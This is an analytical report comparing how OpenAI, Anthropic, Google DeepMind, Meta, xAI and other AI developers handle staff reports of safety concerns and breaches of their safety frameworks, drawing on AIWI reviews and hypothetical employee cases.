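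OpenAI also lists the kinds of misconduct that staff should report about one another, including media leaks, "mishandling restricted data" and taking documents outside the company's systems. The policy therefore protects people who raise concerns and also helps the company find people who disclose its information. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, describes a dispute later that year over whether three dismissed researchers had been raising concerns or disclosing company information.

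The policy's wording on external reporting is much firmer than before. Staff are "always free" to report to an outside authority and need not tell OpenAI first, and OpenAI promises to protect them if they act in good faith. The list of authorities now includes Congress and the California Attorney General, but not journalists. Staff can tell the Attorney General about breaches of SB 53 or potentially catastrophic safety issues.

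OpenAI still "strongly" encourages staff to report internally, but its policy does not mention that reporting only internally can reduce their legal protection. As AIWI explains, the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal finance law, do not protect people who report internally but not to the SEC. An employee with a securities complaint who follows OpenAI's advice and does not also report to the SEC would therefore give up one of the stronger protections available.

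### The missing ban on unmasking reporters

The thirteen-page policy does not repeat the 2024 ban on seeking out anonymous reporters. Instead, OpenAI now says it has "no way to access the metadata" that would identify a person who reports anonymously through the Integrity Line, and that it sends any follow-up questions through the line. It also says it will respect a request for anonymity on the safety track.

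The new assurances are useful, and the technical one probably protects employees better than a rule would if a determined investigator has access to server logs. But they do not replace the deleted ban, because a director who has narrowed the possible authors of a report to a few people can still ask each of them whether they wrote it. In 2024 that would have broken an explicit rule. Now an employee would have to argue that the questions were retaliation, as an adverse action intended to discourage people from raising concerns. OpenAI has not explained the deletion, which may have been an accident in a rewrite that quadrupled the policy's length. AIWI's review of the revision doesn't mention the deletion.

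### The country appendix

The last four pages adapt the policy to local law in the European Union, India, Ireland, Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The EU part, which applies in member states where OpenAI has 50 or more employees, is the most generous. It extends protection to everyone the Whistleblowing Directive covers. In it, OpenAI promises to arrange a meeting with Compliance on request and not to reveal a reporter's identity to anyone beyond authorised staff without explicit consent, unless the law requires it. The appendix also sets out the Directive's conditions for going public.

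Much of the rest of the policy covers narrower matters. The Indian provisions deal mostly with sexual harassment committees. The Irish provisions list additional kinds of wrongdoing, including attempts to conceal any of the others, and give the address of the Protected Disclosures Commissioner. In Korea, OpenAI reserves the right to confirm the identity of the person reporting in harassment cases.

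The appendix shows that OpenAI can make stronger promises when a law requires them. OpenAI promises a researcher in Dublin that nobody will pass on her name without her consent, but it promises her colleague in San Francisco, who may be working on the same model, only that her name will be shared on "a strict need-to-know basis".

### OpenAI's reasons

On the page introducing the revision, OpenAI (2026) says it has the policy because rigorous debate is essential to making AI safe and beneficial. It says the policy protects employees' rights to raise issues and to make disclosures to government agencies. OpenAI distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets. It says that because the technology matters to American national security, confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. It describes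 this limit as common in the industry.

These are reasons for having a policy, but OpenAI does not say why it published the text or why it rewrote it when it did. It also does not say who decides whether a given detail is part of a safety concern or a trade secret. This matters a great deal to someone thinking of talking to an outside researcher, because almost any specific warning about an unreleased model contains information that OpenAI could regard as secret. It hardly matters for concerns raised inside the company or with a regulator, where the exception applies.

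### One skipped test, two tracks

Suppose Ines, the engineer from Norwell, now works at OpenAI and again believes a launch skipped a required test. The requirement comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers every frontier model the company plans to release. Before deployment, each model goes through automated tests for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders that recommends what to do next. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees it.

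In one version of the story, Ines finds messages in which the launch lead tells the team to drop the cybersecurity tests and keep the gap out of the report. This looks like misconduct because it appears to be an intentional violation of the company's testing policy. She files a report through the Integrity Line on Monday 2 March.

1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report by Wednesday 4 March.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case, perhaps to Compliance. It may notify the Audit Committee if the allegation is serious enough.
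3. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.
4. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then takes them to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline.
5. Ines should have an update by 1 April, unless there are extenuating circumstances, and OpenAI will tell her when it has resolved the issue.

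This is a respectable procedure for an American employer, but its weak point is step 4. If the launch lead was following a vice-president's orders, Ines cannot tell from the policy who the appropriate manager would be. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts when it assigns the case in step 2, but it does not promise to check again when it decides the outcome.

The procedure also focuses on the launch lead's conduct. The investigators could do everything right and discipline the lead in April while customers keep using a model that nobody has tested for cyberattacks. None of the steps requires OpenAI to pause the release or run the tests, though OpenAI does promise in its Preparedness Framework to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when it substantiates a report. Ines would do well to report the same facts as a safety concern at the same time.

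In the other version, nobody has hidden anything. The team distilled the new model, a small one, from an older model by training it on the older model's outputs. The Preparedness Framework covers distilled models if their capabilities have increased by an unexpectedly large amount. The launch team saw modest gains, concluded that the framework did not apply, and released the model without the full tests. Ines thinks the model's hacking skills have improved a great deal. The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model.

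OpenAI would like Ines to argue her case in the launch meeting first. She also has a right under the framework to request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, from which she could see whether the group had considered the question at all. If she is still worried, she goes to Compliance, which consults experts. Compliance aims to find out whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and will not rule on whether the model is dangerous.

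If the launch team settled the question alone, the safety track could work well. Compliance would see that the Safety Advisory Group had never considered an ambiguous case and could send it to the group, which might then order the tests. Under the 2024 policy, a concern about a launch would have gone to the team responsible, so Ines is better off under the revised policy.

But suppose the group did consider the model, spent ten minutes on it and agreed with the launch team. Compliance may then conclude that Ines is objecting to a business or policy decision that OpenAI made "with appropriate stakeholder involvement", and close the matter. Ines objected that the decision was wrong, which a review of who took part in it may not address. AIWI advises insiders to ask themselves how likely it is that senior management is unaware of the issue. An internal report is most useful when leaders do not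 know about the problem. Here they know and disagree, and Ines has no deadline to point to and no right of appeal.

The hardest case for the policy lies between these two. Ines may see only that the tests are missing. It would take an investigation to find out whether someone dropped them on purpose, forgot them, or judged them unnecessary, yet whether she gets one depends on the answer. The policy does not specify who classifies a mixed report. It also gives her an incentive to allege intent, since that would get her a two-day acknowledgement and a formal inquiry, while a more careful report that accused nobody might get neither.

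An employee who notices a problem may at first know too little to tell what caused it. In a letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (Warren and Trahan) recall that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. An employee who noticed the missing approval at the time could hardly have known whether it was a deliberate breach or a misunderstanding between the two companies.

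OpenAI's documents are not quite consistent on unintended breaches of its Preparedness Framework. In the framework, OpenAI tells staff to report potential violations through the Raising Concerns Policy and commits to "track and appropriately investigate" any reported noncompliance. When OpenAI wrote this in April 2025, the 2024 policy was in force, and any breach of the framework counted as misconduct, intended or not. Under the 2026 policy, an unintended breach probably goes to a process that OpenAI expressly says is not a formal investigation. The two documents could be reconciled, since "appropriately" need not mean formally, but an employee who read only the framework would expect more than the policy provides.

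### AIWI's review

On 27 January 2026, two weeks after the revision, AIWI published a review of both versions. It had already evaluated the 2024 text against Transparency International's principles and the EU Whistleblowing Directive, and had compared the wording with OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. Its assessment of the 2026 text is preliminary.

Six outside experts helped evaluate the 2024 policy. Vandekerckhove, who convened the work on ISO 37002, is a professor of business ethics. Jennifer Gibson co-founded Psst.org, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, and Sonya Smallets is an employment lawyer in San Francisco. Ashley Gjøvik is a former Apple employee who, according to AIWI, faced retaliation for reporting internally. Kosmas Zittel and Detlev Böttcher come from Whistleblower-Netzwerk, AIWI's host. The group knows the subject well but leans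 towards the side of people who report concerns. Someone who had run a corporate investigations team might have given more weight to fairness to the accused or the burden of handling weak reports.

AIWI credited the 2024 policy with several strengths, including its anonymous channel, its coverage of contractors and the fact that it was public at all. It also found seven priority faults that it thought would deter well-informed insiders from reporting safety concerns:

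- The legal team's control of reports created a conflict of interest.
- The policy showed no independent oversight of the system, for example by the board.
- OpenAI published no indicators of whether the system worked.
- It did not commit to keeping reporters informed.
- Standard at-will terms probably overrode its promises of protection.
- Staff could not tell what would trigger an independent investigation.
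- The policy did not specify who could learn a reporter's identity.

All seven are fair readings of the three pages, although the second needs some qualification. OpenAI did mention a process for escalating some reports to the Audit Committee, but it did not indicate that the committee supervised the system as a whole.

AIWI judged that the revision "significantly or partially" met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. The three critical improvements were the larger role of Compliance, the separate category for AI safety, and the new deadlines. AIWI said the first two only partly met its concerns. The review does not go through all 13 recommendations individually, so readers cannot tell how many of the 8 were fully met.

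AIWI gives OpenAI too much credit for its deadlines. It lists the two-day acknowledgement, the 30-day update and a follow-up check 30 to 45 days after a case closes, without noting that all three appear under the misconduct track. OpenAI also says only that it "may" do the follow-up check for certain types of concern, such as retaliation or harassment. Safety concerns matter most to AIWI, which exists to help people who report AI risks, but they have no deadlines because OpenAI created a separate category for them. AIWI counts that change as progress too.

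AIWI then lists the gaps that remain, and most of them hold up well against the text.

OpenAI's promise that it "will protect you from Retaliation" is strongly worded, but the policy never says that the promise gives employees contractual rights or that it may go beyond what the law requires. AIWI is right that employees cannot tell which parts a court would enforce. AIWI also wanted an assurance about attorney-client privilege, the rule that lets a company keep its communications with its lawyers out of court. If lawyers run an investigation, an employee who later sues over retaliation may be unable to obtain its records. The revised policy contains no such assurance, and Security Legal is among the teams that typically lead investigations.

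Compliance now coordinates everything, but the policy does not specify whom Compliance answers to. The EU appendix calls it "the impartial function", but the main text does not. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that those who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. If that is still true, OpenAI could fix much of this gap in independence by adding one sentence to the policy. Until it does, employees cannot hold the company to the practice it described in the survey.

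OpenAI's policy has no appeals process. A reporter who disagrees with the result cannot take the matter to the Safety and Security Committee, because only Compliance can escalate it. The reporter is free to go to an outside authority, which is the nearest thing to an appeal, but this helps less when the risk breaks no law and no authority is responsible for it.

AIWI correctly points out that OpenAI's promise to ask for consent before sharing a reporter's identity appears only in the EU appendix. The nearest equivalent elsewhere is for the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI says it will try to notify reporters before disclosing their identity to the authorities. AIWI could also have mentioned here that American staff have lost the ban on unmasking reporters, the only point on which their text is weaker than it was in 2024.

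**Monitoring.** The policy contains no performance indicators and does not commit OpenAI to reporting on the system to the board, staff or public. But OpenAI says that Compliance tracks each concern, so the company should at least have the raw figures for Level 2 of AIWI's scale.

AIWI also found that the revision leaves out several duties that SB 53 imposes, such as monthly updates to the person who reported a concern. AIWI repeatedly acknowledges that OpenAI may carry out some of these duties without writing them down. It worries that some staff will stay silent when they would have been safe, and that others will rely on protection that does not exist.

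### Since January 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have updated the policy since January, and its page still showed that month's date in July 2026. The company has instead added related documents.

In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets Californian and European rules on advanced AI. The framework lists "employee escalation" as one way OpenAI may detect a safety incident, after which its response teams look for the root cause. An employee who reports that a model has done something alarming might therefore get an investigation that the safety track does not offer. The document does not mention the Raising Concerns Policy, so staff cannot tell from it whether a report to the Integrity Line would reach those teams. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach,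 so the mismatch over investigations is still there.

In September, OpenAI published six reports of models behaving in ways it did not intend, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which explains how it tracks, investigates and discloses such cases. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues. This process could be more useful than the policy's safety track to a researcher concerned about something a model did, but it is less obviously suited to Ines's complaint, which is about something her colleagues did not do.

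AIWI promised in January to publish a full evaluation of the revised policy soon, after showing the evaluation to OpenAI for comment and asking about practices that the policy leaves out. In June 2026, AIWI's page still described the evaluation as forthcoming, and it does not appear to have come out since.

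## Anthropic's policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), while OpenAI's covers concerns ranging from padded expenses to dangerous models. Anthropic's is called the RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy ("the reporting policy" below). Anthropic published the first version in December 2025. It gave staff a stronger version in February 2026 and published that version in March.

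### The internal line before publication

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to having a policy for reporting noncompliance by the time it reached ASL-3, a level of safeguards meant for more dangerous models. The reporting policy was to allow anonymous feedback and have "an appropriate reporting chain". Anthropic met this commitment early. In 2024, when all of its models were still at the lower level, ASL-2, staff mentioned an anonymous reporting line in public online discussions.

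Outsiders asked who read the reports, what they could be about, and what would happen to someone whose report only a few people could have written. An Anthropic employee answered by going through the steps as a user. An internal link led to a two-page document setting out the scope, the people covered and the procedure, and from there to a reporting platform run by another company. Anyone with the link could use the platform, so a person could report from a home computer or after leaving Anthropic. The platform issued a random password that let the person log back in to add details and exchange messages. Terracol recommends this kind of two-way anonymous channel. The employee acknowledged that if only one person could have written a report, Anthropic could do little beyond promising not to retaliate.

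Reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who oversees the RSP, then Sam McCandlish. Anyone who didn't trust the RSO with a report could take it to the board through Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. One questioner pointed out that she is the sister of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, so staff with a concern about him would have to take it to his sister or to an executive who worked for him. The employee expected her to give such a concern a fair hearing, but accepted that it might be uncomfortable and offered to suggest another board member as an option.

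The same discussions covered why the policy was private. A critic could think of no reason to withhold it except that the details might look weak. The employee replied that the document mattered little compared with whether the company upheld it, and that releasing internal documents takes review time and invites misreadings. The critic partly conceded, agreeing that companies get too little credit for publishing good policies, and proposed that an outside auditor read the policy and publish a verdict. The employee had a point about practice, but the time needed to review two pages is a weak excuse for withholding them, and Anthropic eventually published the policy.

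Another outsider asked where staff should go if they feared that a model threatened national security. The employee who answered thought this was a question for governments, and did not see why a government would get involved over a company's voluntary commitments. That was a fair description of the law at the time.

### What the policy covers

The reporting policy does not cover fraud, harassment or violations of law in general. For those, Anthropic refers staff to a broader document, the Safety and Compliance Reporting and Non Retaliation Policy, which it does not appear to have published. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) described the company's other policies as "not-yet-public", and in November 2026 Anthropic's RSP page still linked only to the RSP reporting policy.

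Anthropic offers only a short summary of the rest, on its Transparency Hub. As of July 2026, the summary listed three channels for AI safety concerns: an emergency alerting system for potentially harmful uses of Anthropic's services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting potential violations of the RSP. It mentioned confidentiality protections but described only the RSP channel as anonymous.

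This matters to a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous even though Anthropic has followed every rule in the RSP. At OpenAI that would be an AI Safety Concern, and an outsider can read how Compliance would handle it. At Anthropic it seems to belong in the general forum or under the unpublished policy. Anthropic promised, in a footnote to version 2.2 of the RSP, in force from May 2025, to give staff pathways to raise any issue related to the RSP, including "the overall risk levels of our models". The governance section of the current version has no such sentence.

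For an actual breach, however, Anthropic's scope is simpler than OpenAI's. The RSP refers to "potential noncompliance" without mentioning intent, so an engineer who sees that a required test is missing can tell which procedure applies without working out whether a colleague dropped it on purpose.

It is less clear whom the policy covers. According to AIWI, Anthropic wrote it "specifically" for employees and board members, but research partners and organisations that evaluate models also seem to be allowed to use the channel. An outside evaluator could well be the first to notice that Anthropic had misreported a test, so it matters whether the policy protects everyone who can use the channel.

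### The December 2025 version

Under the December text, a person reports through a hotline run by Navex, whose figures on anonymous reports Terracol cites. The report goes to the RSO, who by then was Jared Kaplan, or to the president if it concerns the RSO's conduct. The RSO decides whether to investigate, and the board receives periodic updates.

The RSO is an odd choice to receive these reports. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, the same officer approved training and deployment decisions, approved the supporting safety reports, and made judgment calls on what the RSP meant. Where the RSP was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of the RSO or the chief executive. So an employee who thought that a launch had broken the RSP would, by default, report it to the person who had approved the launch and whose reading of the rule would prevail. This arrangement suits honest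 mistakes by other people, since the RSO knows the rules best and can fix a problem quickly. It is much less suitable for a mistake by the RSO, and the exception for reports about the RSO's conduct helps only if the employee realises that the RSO was involved.

The discretion over investigations is also hard to reconcile with version 2.2 of the RSP, then in force, in which Anthropic promised to "track and investigate any reported or otherwise identified potential instances of noncompliance". A reader of the RSP would have expected more than the reporting policy gave, although the two are consistent if a first look at a report counts as an investigation.

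Anthropic seems to have chosen the president as the recipient of reports about the RSO to meet another promise in version 2.2, that such reports could reach one or more board members. The president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the board, so the arrangement satisfies the wording, but it does not resolve the difficulty the questioner raised in 2024.

### The February 2026 version

Anthropic rewrote its reporting policy when it rewrote the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It posted the new reporting policy on 24 March and said that staff had received it the month before.

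| | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How to report | Third-party hotline | Hotline or email |
| Informal questions | No provision | Allowed, but they do not count as a report |
| Who receives a report | The RSO | A choice of senior recipients, with names redacted in the public copy |
| If the RSO is the subject | The president | The reporter can choose someone other than the RSO |
| Investigation | At the RSO's discretion | Promised |
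| Routine news for the board | Periodic updates | Quarterly updates |
| Substantiated, material safety risk | No separate provision | Prompt notice to the board, and possibly to the public |
| Deadline for replying to the reporter | None | None |
| Appeal | None | None |

The new version also involves Anthropic's Integrity and Compliance team and provides for testing the hotline. Testing is a modest but sensible addition, because some companies' hotlines don't work in practice.

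The promise to investigate is the most important change because the RSO can no longer dismiss a report without investigating it. It also makes the reporting policy consistent with the RSP. OpenAI had made the opposite change a month earlier for unintended breaches of its Preparedness Framework.

The board updates have changed more than the table shows. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, the RSO was to update the board on "substantial cases" and overall trends, and to notify it promptly of breaches that posed material risk. This left the RSO to decide which cases were substantial, and the board might never hear about a report he had dismissed. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises the board quarterly updates on reports "whether substantiated or not". Directors can now ask why a case was closed, which was difficult when they heard only about cases the RSO thought serious.

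Anthropic "may" give public notice, but doesn't have to, when a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. The company decides whether a report meets both conditions. It has good reason not to promise notice in every case, since disclosing that a safeguard has failed could help someone exploit the failure. But because notice is optional, outsiders can't infer anything from its absence.

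The choice of recipients addresses much of the criticism from 2024, but exactly how much is hard to judge because their names are redacted. Employees presumably see the full list, but outsiders cannot check whether any recipient is independent of the executives who approve releases. Anthropic says in the RSP that the recipients will include at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and at least one board member if the report is about the RSO. The reporting policy does not repeat the second condition, so an employee who reads only that policy would not know about it.

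The two conditions also do not cover complaints about the chief executive. An executive who does not report to the RSO may still report to the chief executive, who also sits on the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who help choose its board, would be an obvious alternative recipient. In 2023 the RSO had to send both the board and the trust a quarterly report noting "any deficiencies in implementation". The current noncompliance clause mentions only the board.

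### One report under both versions

Suppose that Ines now works at Anthropic, which has released a model along with a safety report. The report gives a reassuring result for a test of whether the model can help people make biological weapons. Ines knows that the test crashed halfway through. Nobody ran it again, and the figures in the report come from an older model. The chief executive and the RSO approved the report, but she doesn't know whether they were aware of this.

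First, let her find this out in January 2026, when the December policy is in force.

1. She files an anonymous report through the hotline on Monday 5 January. Since she has no evidence against the RSO, she doesn't present the report as one about his conduct, and it goes to him.
2. The RSO decides whether to investigate. He may be alarmed and order the test that day. Or he may think that the two models are so alike that the old figures will do, and leave it there.
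3. If he investigates and finds a breach, the RSP requires proportionate corrective action and a written record. He must tell the board promptly if the risk is material.
4. If he does not investigate, the board may learn of the report only as part of a trend. Nobody has to tell Ines anything by any date.

If she had accused the RSO of knowing about the old figures, her report would have gone to the president. As with OpenAI's two tracks, a more cautious report gets weaker treatment, though here the difference is who reads it.

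Now suppose she finds it out in April, under the February policy. She first asks the people responsible, informally, whether a safety report may reuse results from an older model. Someone tells her that it is usually fine if the models are similar. That answer may be enough for her, as it must be for many people with doubts about a document as long and technical as the RSP. But because her question does not count as a report, it does not oblige Anthropic to investigate or to tell the board. And if an anonymous report about reused results arrives a week later, the person who answered her question will probably guess that she wrote it.

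She reports anyway, on Monday 6 April, to a recipient other than the RSO. Anthropic has to investigate. The report should appear in the next quarterly update to the board even if the investigator finds nothing wrong. If the investigator agrees with her and considers the risk material, the board hears about it promptly, and the public may too.

Deciding whether the risk is material could be difficult in her case, because nobody has finished the test that would show whether the model is dangerous. An investigator would be wrong to wait for evidence of danger before calling the risk material. The sensible course would be to run the test first, which the promise of corrective action supports but does not require.

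Ines is clearly better off in April, except in her own dealings with the company. The RSP's only indication of timing is "promptly investigate", and the reporting policy sets no deadline for acknowledging her report or telling her the outcome. The EU Directive sets deadlines for acknowledgement and feedback, and OpenAI sets itself shorter ones for misconduct reports. Ines also has no appeal if Anthropic's investigator wrongly accepts that the old figures were good enough. The directors will learn that the company closed a case from a summary by management, which need not include her answer to the investigator's reasoning.

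### Activity "protected by law"

The reporting policy forbids retaliation for "protected activity", which it defines as action "protected by law". It lists raising concerns internally about RSP compliance as one such activity. This may be inconsistent with the definition, because it is unclear which law protects an employee who reports only a breach of the RSP.

Anthropic has been careful to keep the RSP separate from its legal duties. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls the policy "our voluntary framework" and says it uses the term "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as defined in any statute. Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. Some RSP breaches will also break a law or involve a danger that SB 53 covers, but others won't. For example, the RSP requires a report on the risks of Anthropic's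 models every three to six months, and publishing one in the seventh month would breach the RSP but probably no statute.

An employer's lawyer would say that the definition governs the list. On this reading, an internal RSP report is protected activity only if a statute makes it so, and the clause adds nothing to employees' existing rights. The clause would not protect the person who complained about the late report.

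An employee's lawyer would argue that Anthropic meant to protect all RSP reports, because it would otherwise be strange to put them on the list in a policy that deals with nothing else. The RSP supports this reading, since Anthropic says there, without qualification, that it "will protect reporters from retaliation". But a company cannot extend a statute by stating that the statute applies. It can bind itself by contract, though the employee would then face the usual difficulty of showing that a workplace policy formed part of the contract. If she managed that, the bad drafting might help her, because courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it.

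Anthropic probably intended something closer to the employee's reading, but it is safer to plan around the employer's. Ines has a better case than most, since a published safety report with false test results might break a law against deceiving customers or investors, and California's section 1102.5 could then protect her. She should still see a lawyer before relying on that protection. Anthropic could settle the matter by saying it will treat every good-faith report of an RSP breach as protected, whether or not a statute covers it.

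### AIWI's first assessment

In its first thoughts on the policy, published on 18 December 2025, AIWI praised Anthropic as the second major AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy and the first to do so "without regulatory or scandal-driven pressure". It also called Anthropic the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring its whistleblowing system. It based this on Anthropic's promise to "measure and verify compliance to this policy" through ongoing monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI acknowledged it did not know what Anthropic would measure or how, but thought the promise "still sounds promising".

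No scandal preceded the policy's publication, so that part of the praise is deserved. But Anthropic was under some regulatory pressure. It was preparing for SB 53 and published its framework for complying with the law in the same month.

AIWI wanted to clarify three matters before evaluating the policy in depth:

- how the policy relates to Anthropic's other internal policies, which AIWI found "a bit confusing";
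- the legal basis for treating internal RSP concerns as protected from retaliation;
- how far the policy covers research partners and the extended workforce.

AIWI's three questions were the right ones, but Anthropic's note on the February update doesn't address them. The note mentions more reporting channels, the informal inquiries and the fit with the new RSP. The broader policy would probably answer the first question if Anthropic released it. AIWI does not appear to have published its in-depth evaluation.

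According to the December assessment, Anthropic is one of two major companies, out of six, that publish their policies. The "no" still listed for Anthropic at Level 1 in June 2026 was therefore probably out of date.

AIWI hoped that Anthropic would next publish figures on how staff use the channel and what comes of their reports, which AIWI said would make Anthropic the first AI company at Level 2. Anthropic had already shared some information about usage informally, and AIWI wrote that a commitment to do so regularly "would be a strong signal". AIWI's assessment does not mention that Anthropic had already made such a commitment in version 2.2 of the RSP, where it promised to "periodically release information on internal reports of potential instances of non-compliance".

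### Later versions of the RSP

The latest version of the RSP, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and does not include that promise. Anthropic could still publish figures periodically, but the RSP no longer commits it to doing so. The public may instead receive a notice in serious cases. The board now has a firmer right to information about reports than it had in 2025.

Anthropic has revised the RSP four times since February without changing the clause on noncompliance reports, but other changes to the RSP affect what the reporting channel can do. Anthropic's page listed no newer version of the reporting policy in November 2026, so the February version appears to be current.

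The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contains fewer firm commitments that the company could breach. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to put specified safeguards in place before going ahead with more dangerous models. The third separates Anthropic's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic publishes its safety goals in a roadmap, and these "are not hard commitments". Its reason is that if it paused while less careful developers went ahead, the world might end up less safe. As a result, the reporting policy no longer covers some concerns. An employee who sees the company miss a security goal on the roadmap has probably not seen a breach unless the company also hides the failure, which the RSP requires it to report. The breaches that employees can still report are largely procedural,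 such as a late or misleading risk report, or a release that is justified by comparison with riskier competitors but lacks the required approval of the board and the trust.

The other change allows Anthropic to show its unredacted risk reports to fewer employees. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance were to receive them. Since July, Anthropic has required only that at least 200 employees see them, with a minimally redacted version for the rest. It says that some material is too sensitive to circulate so widely, especially as the company grows. This is a reasonable security measure, but the RSP relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much. With fewer such readers, fewer people could make that objection, and it is easier to guess who sent an anonymous one.

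## Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others: companies that disclose only parts

OpenAI and Anthropic are still the only leading AI developers known to have published a whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. It lists no published policy for the other seven, and none of them appears to have published one since. Five of the seven have disclosed something less than a policy, such as a code of conduct or a sentence on a website.

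| Company | What is public | Does the policy cover breaches of a safety framework? | Reason given for keeping the policy private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Yes, according to Google | None; Google counts its code as a public policy |
| Meta | Code of conduct, harassment policy, link to a hotline | Yes, according to Meta | Staff can read it and the code summarises it |
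| xAI | A statement about reporting to government | xAI did not tick this in either of its surveys | "Only applies to xAI employees" |
| Mistral | A statement that a policy exists | No published framework | None |
| Alibaba | Code of ethics | No published framework | None |
| Z.ai | Nothing | No published framework | None |
| DeepSeek | Nothing | No published framework | None |

### What a reader can find

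In its code of conduct, Google sets out where staff can take a concern and what they can raise, and promises not to retaliate. The code covers Google's extended workforce as well as employees. A Google DeepMind employee who found that her team had skipped a test required by its Frontier Safety Framework could learn from the code where to report it, but not how soon anyone had to answer or what would happen if the person handling her report had approved the release. Google's internal policies may cover both points, but while an employee could presumably read them, a job applicant could not.

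Meta's code goes a little further. It also describes how the company investigates reports, and Meta provides a public link to its hotline, the Integrity Line. But the code mentions the most important document, the Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, without linking to it, and outsiders cannot retrieve it. They have only a summary of Meta's whistleblowing rules, although the company does publish its harassment policy.

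xAI has stated that its employees have whistleblower protections for telling government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". This would not help Ines much. A skipped test is rarely an imminent threat, and the statement covers reports to government, not reports inside the company.

Mistral's disclosure is about as short. The company says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel for "users" to report potential issues or fraud concerns. It is unclear whether "users" means staff, customers or both. Because Mistral is based in Paris, the EU Whistleblowing Directive almost certainly requires it to have an internal channel and meet the Directive's deadlines, so its employees may be better protected than its one-sentence disclosure suggests.

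Alibaba's code of ethics mentions whistleblower rules that the company may update. The code directs reports of breaches of the law, the code itself or other company policies to a compliance officer, and it forbids retaliation. The index cites a copy from 2014. According to the Future of Life Institute, an Alibaba employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault in 2021, after the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager, but three months later it dismissed the employee, saying that she had spread false information and damaged its reputation. An executive who resigned over the affair denied ignoring her complaint and sued her for defamation. The case did not involve AI, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on a one-line promise in a code.

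Z.ai and DeepSeek have published nothing about whistleblowing. Like Alibaba and Mistral, they also have no published safety framework, so even with a good whistleblowing policy, an employee who thought a release was reckless would have no public commitment to point to.

Neither the index nor AIWI's campaign covers Microsoft or Amazon. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as an example of high transparency about internal whistleblowing, including annual statistics. By its account, Microsoft already publishes the kind of results that none of AIWI's six target companies has released. However, this praise is for Microsoft's general system and does not establish how the company would treat a breach of its AI safety commitments. Amazon does not appear to have published a whistleblowing policy that deals with AI safety.

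### What the companies say about their private policies

The Future of Life Institute surveys companies about their whistleblowing policies and publishes the answers. The companies mostly choose their answers from a list, and nobody outside can compare these answers with the text of the policies.

Google's answers to the Winter 2025 survey, which the Future of Life Institute published, describe what would be the strongest policy of any leading developer. According to Google:

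- the policy covers breaches of its safety framework, and also credible safety concerns that break no rule;
- the company acknowledges a report within 7 days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90;
- reporters can go to the company's leadership and to regulators if it misses those deadlines;
- investigators can look into senior management and hire outside experts without asking permission.

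OpenAI does not commit to any deadlines for safety concerns, and Anthropic does not commit to deadlines for concerns of any kind. In the 2026 survey, Google said only that nothing had changed since the previous year.

OpenAI's case gives some indication of how far to trust survey answers like these, because its answers and its policy are both public. OpenAI claimed "full" protection for disclosures to outsiders, but its policy protects only reports to government agencies. Google chose the same answer to the same question, which gave accredited journalists as an example of outsiders. Yet Google also answered that confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses in its agreements can limit public disclosure, though not internal reports or reports to regulators. The two answers are hard to reconcile for an employee thinking of talking to a reporter. Google's policies may explain the difference,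 but for now it would be unwise to assume that the more generous answer is the true one.

Meta's 2026 answers on scope resemble Google's. Meta said its policy covers breaches of its safety framework, pressure to compromise safety standards, and misleading statements to outsiders about AI, and that it protects former employees and contractors. It gave no answer about deadlines.

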